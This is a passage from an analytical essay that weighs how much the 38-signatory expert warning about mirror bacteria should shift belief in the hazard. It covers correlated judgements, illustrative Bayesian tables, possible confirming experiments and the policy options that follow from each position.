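The selection argument fits most of these people poorly, since people rarely become plant scientists because they fear mirror bacteria. It fits the biosecurity specialists better. The author list was also filtered later, because it can't include anyone who read the analysis and remained unconvinced. If 60% of people who examine a real hazard become worried, and 20% of those who examine an unreal one do, as in the earlier examples, then 38 worried scientists could come from about 63 people who examined a real hazard or 190 who examined an unreal one. An outsider therefore needs to know how many people the group approached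 and how many declined.

Church's change of mind is better evidence than the group's general report of early scepticism, because he had put his old view on record. It is still only a single, well-known case.

The signatories reached their conclusion together, in a working group led by John Glass of the Venter Institute and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak. Jaspreet Pannu, a biosecurity researcher, wrote the first draft, the core group revised it, and the other authors then commented. Nineteen of the 38 also contributed to the accompanying 299-page technical report. The other 19 may have checked its argument closely or relied on colleagues for the parts outside their fields.

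The range of disciplines makes the experts' agreement more impressive, but less than it might seem, because different specialists judged different steps of one argument. An immunologist can judge whether a body would fail to notice the bacterium, and an ecologist can judge whether it would survive outdoors. Suppose the worst outcome requires three independent steps and an outsider gives each a 50% chance. If a specialist on each step persuades the outsider to raise that step's chance to 80%, the chance that all three hold rises from 12.5% to 51%. That multiplies the odds by about 7, whereas two independent judgements of the whole danger that each tripled the odds would multiply them by 9.

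Later endorsements also overlap with the original group. Two of the 12 people at the British meeting, Gregory Winter and Patrick Yizhi Cai, had signed the warning. The WHO relied heavily on the *Science* article and quoted its main recommendation. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes an American policy meeting of more than 125 people that the Dialogues Fund helped pay for. Smithsonian Magazine (2025) reports that Glass told *Nature* "pretty much everybody agrees" mirror life would be bad. But if most of them learned of the danger from his group's report, their agreement adds little evidence.

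Signatories can also agree on the danger but disagree about the remedy. Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs both signed, then joined three other scholars in proposing a more flexible policy. Their paper, *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025), proposes that researchers stop and reassess the risks at set points. By Dellsén's reasoning, such open disagreement on a related question makes it less likely that the signatories were all just following a leader.

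Imperiale and Casadevall probably add more evidence than most later supporters. They took the main argument from the *Science* article, but they also looked for evidence against it, like the earlier specialist who agrees with a leader only after checking the argument for mistakes. Some natural bacteria have coats that contain amino acids in the mirror form, and animals can produce antibodies against them. The two microbiologists conclude that mammals wouldn't be completely defenceless against mirror bacteria, but that another important part of the immune response would probably fail.

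### Whether research could remove the worry

Laboratories can test parts of the argument without making a mirror organism or anything close to one. Experiments have already shown that mirror proteins resist the cutting that prepares a germ's proteins for immune recognition, and that they don't reliably trigger antibodies. Adamala and colleagues propose more research on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which could also settle much of the dispute about glycans. But this research couldn't show how a whole organism would behave in a forest or an ocean. Lasting concern about mirror bacteria is therefore stronger evidence of a real risk than concern about a hazard that research can't test, but weaker evidence than lasting concern about one that a single safe experiment could rule out.

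The closest past warning is the one about recombinant DNA, when scientists also called for restraint in their own field. The mirror warning is less likely to be corrected as quickly as that one was, because immunologists and ecologists have already helped to write it. Researchers in the 1970s could also test the altered bacteria themselves, which is not yet possible with mirror bacteria.

Imperiale and Casadevall suggest that biology may have a counterpart to the cosmic rays in the collider debates. Most microbes remain unexplored, and if some turned out to be mirror organisms, the rest of life would evidently have coped with them. But there is no evidence that such microbes exist. The fears about recombinant DNA and colliders largely did not come true, but two cases chosen because they resemble this one can't establish how often such fears prove justified.

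### How much the concern should change a prior

In this calculation, "real" means that mirror bacteria would have a serious chance of causing great harm if someone made them. Each independent judgement has a likelihood ratio of 3, as before. The table shows the probability that the hazard is real for three priors and three assumptions about how many independent judgements the 38 signatures represent.

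| Prior | One judgement | Two judgements | Five judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 20% |
| 2% | 5.8% | 15.5% | 83% |
| 10% | 25% | 50% | 96% |

These figures illustrate the method and do not estimate the risk. Nobody has measured the ratio or the prior, and the results run from 0.3% to 96%.

The number of signatures matters much less than the number of independent judgements. At a 2025 summit at Asilomar, 96 biotechnology experts signed a statement agreeing with the *Science* article. If none of them had signed the article, the total would rise from 38 people to 134. With a correlation of 0.2 between the experts' errors, the effective-number formula counts 38 people as 4.5 independent judgements and 134 people as 4.9. Starting from a probability of 2%, the extra signatures raise the result from about 75% to 81%. With a correlation of 0.5, the original 38 count as only 1.9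 judgements, and the result falls to about 15%. Used this way, the formula probably makes large groups look too informative.

Because the draft, technical report and funders were shared, it is hard to defend counting the warning as five independent judgements. One seems too few, because specialists in several fields examined the argument and at least one prominent signatory had publicly held the opposite view. Two is a reasonable working assumption, though those judgements could be worth more if the experts were reluctant to reach them. If one came from a scientist who gave up their own research, it would have the ratio of 8 from the earlier table. Multiplying that by 3 for the other judgement would give a combined ratio of 24, which would raise a 2% prior to 33%.

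If the hazard has a 15.5% chance of being real, and a real hazard has the earlier one in ten chance of ending in disaster, making the organism would carry about a 1.6% risk of catastrophe. The risk today is lower still, because people may never try to make it, or may try and fail.

### What would count as a correction or a confirmation

As with nuclear winter, years in which nobody makes mirror bacteria would not show that the warning was wrong. The warning would be greatly weakened if researchers found that living things already cope with natural mirror microbes, or if experiments showed that the immune systems of many different species recognise and destroy material made of mirror molecules. A result in mice alone would be little evidence about plants or insects. If the organism proved impossible to make, the danger would disappear, but the signatories could still be right about the biology.

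Short of a disaster, the same experiments could confirm the fear if they gave the opposite result, especially if sceptics ran them. Suppose a set of tests would support the fear in 90% of cases where the hazard is real and 40% of cases where it isn't. Someone who starts at 15.5% should move to 29% if the tests support the fear and to 3% if they don't. Before the tests, that person should think a reassuring result slightly more likely than a supportive one. The fear would also gain support if scientists paid to refute the technical report tried hard and failed.

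### What each position recommends

Someone who holds the deference position should accept the specialists' account of how mirror bacteria might evade immune systems, and support their call not to create such bacteria. Deference is less appropriate in deciding which related research to restrict, because values matter there and the specialists disagree.

On the selection position, the 38 signatures count as perhaps one or two judgements. Its holders should ask for the views of people who declined to sign, and for a review by scientists supported by neither the Dialogues Fund nor a mirror-molecule laboratory. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* notes that discussion so far has focused mostly on the dangers, so the review should also look for arguments on the other side.

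People who expect a later correction can be worried now and still predict that immune experiments will make them less worried. They should want those experiments done soon and want rules that expire or loosen if the results are reassuring.

The case for acting on weak evidence is easiest to make when a precaution sacrifices little. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, accept that the risks are uncertain but think "it is best not to find out". A rule against making mirror organisms would sacrifice little if the signatories are right that other methods can produce the useful molecules. The British experts were less sure of this, because chemists can't yet make some promising mirror molecules in large quantities, and easier production is a main reason to want mirror organisms. Even so, the lost benefits would be far smaller than the feared harm, so even a low probability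 of that harm could justify the rule. A ban that also covered mirror molecules could deprive patients of new medicines, so it would need much stronger evidence.
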